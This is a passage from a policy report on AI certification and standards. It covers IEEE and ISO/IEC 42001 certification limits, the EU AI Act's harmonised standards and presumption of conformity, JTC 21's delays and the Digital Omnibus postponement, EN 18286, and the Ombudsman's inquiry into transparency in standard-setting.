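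IEEE's bias criteria address part of this problem by requiring the client to monitor the system for bias, plan how to intervene, and repeat its tests before using the system in a new context. But the published criteria give no expiry date for a certificate and do not specify which changes to a model require a new assessment. Certifiers would also struggle to find such a rule in another standard, since the AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers how a model's performance shifts when developers retrain it.

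To remain useful after updates, a certificate for an AI system would have to name the version tested and list the changes that end its validity. Someone would have to rerun the tests after each of those changes. ISO/IEC 42001 could help, because a certified organisation should already have a procedure for managing changes to its AI. The system certificate and the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would then cover different failures, provided that the outside certifier saw the new test results.

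IEEE has introduced a cheaper label that buyers who see only the logo could easily mistake for certification. Under IEEE's licensing programme, an individual assessor can carry out a "basic review" of a product, and the company then pays $499 a year to list it as "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification.

Some leading AI developers have begun to give outside evaluators continuing access instead. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These evaluators can keep examining a company's models as they change and can publish their findings, subject to redactions, though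 they issue no certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, visits about once a year and reports in private.

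## Standards with legal force: the European attempt and its delays

The auditor of the hiring firm had to accept a ratio of 0.65 because no law or contract in the example required a higher one. A third position in the debate starts from that gap and holds that a standard can support accountability only when a law sets what an organisation must achieve and a regulator can punish it for falling short. The standard would then just explain how to meet the law.

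Since 1985, the European Union has regulated many products by setting "essential requirements" in law and leaving standards bodies to work out the technical details. The European Commission explained this method in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the method to high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. AI can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

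The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This arrangement does well on Bovens's test because the provider answers to a public authority for stated requirements and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

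But the requirements are loosely worded. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that providers will have to work out what counts as "effective" human oversight, or which statistical properties of their data are "appropriate". It expected standards to turn such terms into steps a company can follow.

### What presumption of conformity does

The Commission first asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. For AI, those bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows this harmonised standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means it counts as meeting the requirements that the standard covers.

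The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof. If the hiring firm follows a harmonised standard on datasets, a regulator who thinks the firm's data are unrepresentative must prove it. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't follow one must itself show that its data are good enough. The presumption makes the wording of the standard very important, since a lax standard would protect a careless provider.

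ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission considered using it for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems. It ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and asked for a new European standard.

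According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the AI affects. They also focus on organisations, while the Act needs standards that cover a product from conception through use and later updates. Harmonised standards must contain requirements clear enough to verify, so guidance and recommendations are not sufficient.

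The first criticism is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an impact assessment. But under the Act, a regulator can overrule the organisation's view of how much harm is acceptable.

Harmonised standards will still leave the provider some discretion. The Joint Research Centre doubted that they could prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted the standards to require providers to show that their chosen thresholds are appropriate and effective for the purposes of the Act. The hiring firm might therefore still choose 0.65, but it would have to justify that figure in terms of applicants' rights.

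Colorado treated ISO/IEC 42001 more favourably. Its 2024 AI law named the standard, alongside a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a benchmark for the risk programmes of companies that use high-risk AI. A company that discovered and fixed a violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with either document. The legislature has since postponed the law and revisited its contents, so a company should check the current text before relying on that defence. The original version rewarded compliance with the standard but did not treat a certificate as proof of compliance.

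### Who checks a high-risk system

Many providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems. For Annex III systems, the Act provides for a notified body only in biometrics, which includes identifying people from their faces and recognising their emotions. The hiring firm would check its own tool, draw up the documents, declare that the tool conforms and attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. The supplier of the bank's loan-screening software would do the same. An authority can investigate either company later, but no outsider has to examine either system before it goes on sale.

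A biometrics provider can also assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission may write in their place. If neither exists, it must go to a notified body. Finishing the standards would therefore reduce outside checks in this field.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure in the law for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body examines the device's AI as part of the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a manufacturer may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

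The supply of notified bodies has also been a problem. The 2026 amendments let bodies already designated under the product laws assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, provided their existing designation covered certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It covered ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and the work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies had set up in June 2021. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August,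 but the bodies missed that deadline too.

Part of the delay came from the difficulty of the task. JTC 21 had to begin before legislators settled the text of the Act, and it could borrow less than usual from ISO and IEC because their standards had different aims. Standards bodies also work by consensus, and the Commission wanted small companies, consumers and trade unions to take part as well as large firms. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre reported that experts were struggling to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover, which tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees.

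The drafts also still had basic problems two months before a deadline. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all of them. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main faults lay in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and how they were structured and scoped.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through a national standards body, CEN and CENELEC would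 publish it without the usual formal vote.

Experts on the committee protested. In response to concerns about openness, the two bodies said that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, but that JTC 21 would deal with comments from a successful enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group found a serious flaw during the enquiry, the two bodies might publish the standard anyway. A provider could then rely on the flawed text until a revision replaced it, unless the Commission refused to cite the standard.

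The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules on high-risk systems, citing the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. The rules for Annex III systems, originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

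The effects of the postponement can last well beyond these dates. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The hiring firm could put its tool on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it for years, although a firm that wants to improve its product will find the exemption hard to keep.

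The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. Providers would then have to find their own way to show compliance. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, but was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that fell short of the law.

### The first standard and the missing ones

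The first standard from JTC 21 was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. It reached public enquiry in late 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the two bodies approved it in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

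EN 18286 is another management standard, written for organisations that provide AI systems, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for such things as design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The objection that a sound process can produce an unsafe system therefore applies to EN 18286 as well.

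EN 18286 has a firmer connection to the public interest than ISO/IEC 42001 because it is meant to help providers comply with a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. According to *prEN 18286*, a page on the draft from the Greek standards body ELOT, one annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. Another matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can see which of its existing procedures it might reuse. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for the European standard. In *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains that the draft was deliberately written so that no other standard is a binding part of its requirements.

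Annex ZA matches the clauses of EN 18286 to the articles of the AI Act, and the standard gives no presumption of conformity with requirements the annex does not list. A provider that follows a standard for Article 17 still has to show that its data are suitable under Article 10 and that its system is accurate enough under Article 15.

Even for Article 17, the legal position is not entirely clear. In its revised request of June 2025, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity in Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. Article 17 is in the next part of the Act, among the provider's duties. The Commission plainly believes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17, since it tested ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. A new paragraph about future standards in the 2026 amendments also mentions a presumption for both parts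 of the Act. A court could well agree with the Commission, but EN 18286 may not give providers complete certainty.

The standards that would cover the AI system itself more directly are still unfinished. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline listed everything else in the request as under development, including prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets ("prEN" marks a draft). The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is already on sale, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026, but buying the draft gives a provider no legal protection. Until the Commission cites these standards, a provider of high-risk AI can obtain a presumption of conformity for how it is managed but not for how well its system works.

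Standards for the large general-purpose models from companies such as Anthropic and Google are further behind. The Commission has not yet requested any, and instead points the models' developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Who oversees the standard-writers

JTC 21 has to make choices that are partly political, such as how much evidence of fairness a provider must produce. Its members are not elected, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying in Brussels, reported that 55% of the 143 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. It complained to the Ombudsman that July. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

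The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to such standards. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In September 2025, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened the inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she wrote that this position seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

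In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could advise on the law but did not draft or vote. For its final review, the Commission planned to use a checklist requiring that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that any tests be reproducible. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

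On membership, the European Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' figure, unless the two counts covered different people or classified self-employed consultants differently. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission said it did not have this information either.

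The Commission also argued that industry has to be heavily involved because the work requires technical knowledge and companies will be the main users of the standards. It noted that consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations all follow JTC 21 with EU funding, and that the small-business group chairs the working group on risk and quality management. These are fair points, though the funding is modest. The trade union body receives about €366,000 a year on average for its standards work in all fields.

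The Commission's case against more openness was weaker. The campaigners had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out the AI providers whose expertise JTC 21 needs. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but publishing each expert's employer would not exclude anyone. About publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the court's ruling on access does not cover them.

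Anjinho wrote again in April 2026 that the Commission had clarified its oversight, but that public access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants remained an issue. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions.

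The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, but legislators will soon have a chance to act on them. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and a larger role for small companies. The Parliament and the member states could add to it a duty to publish the names and employers of the people who write standards with legal force.
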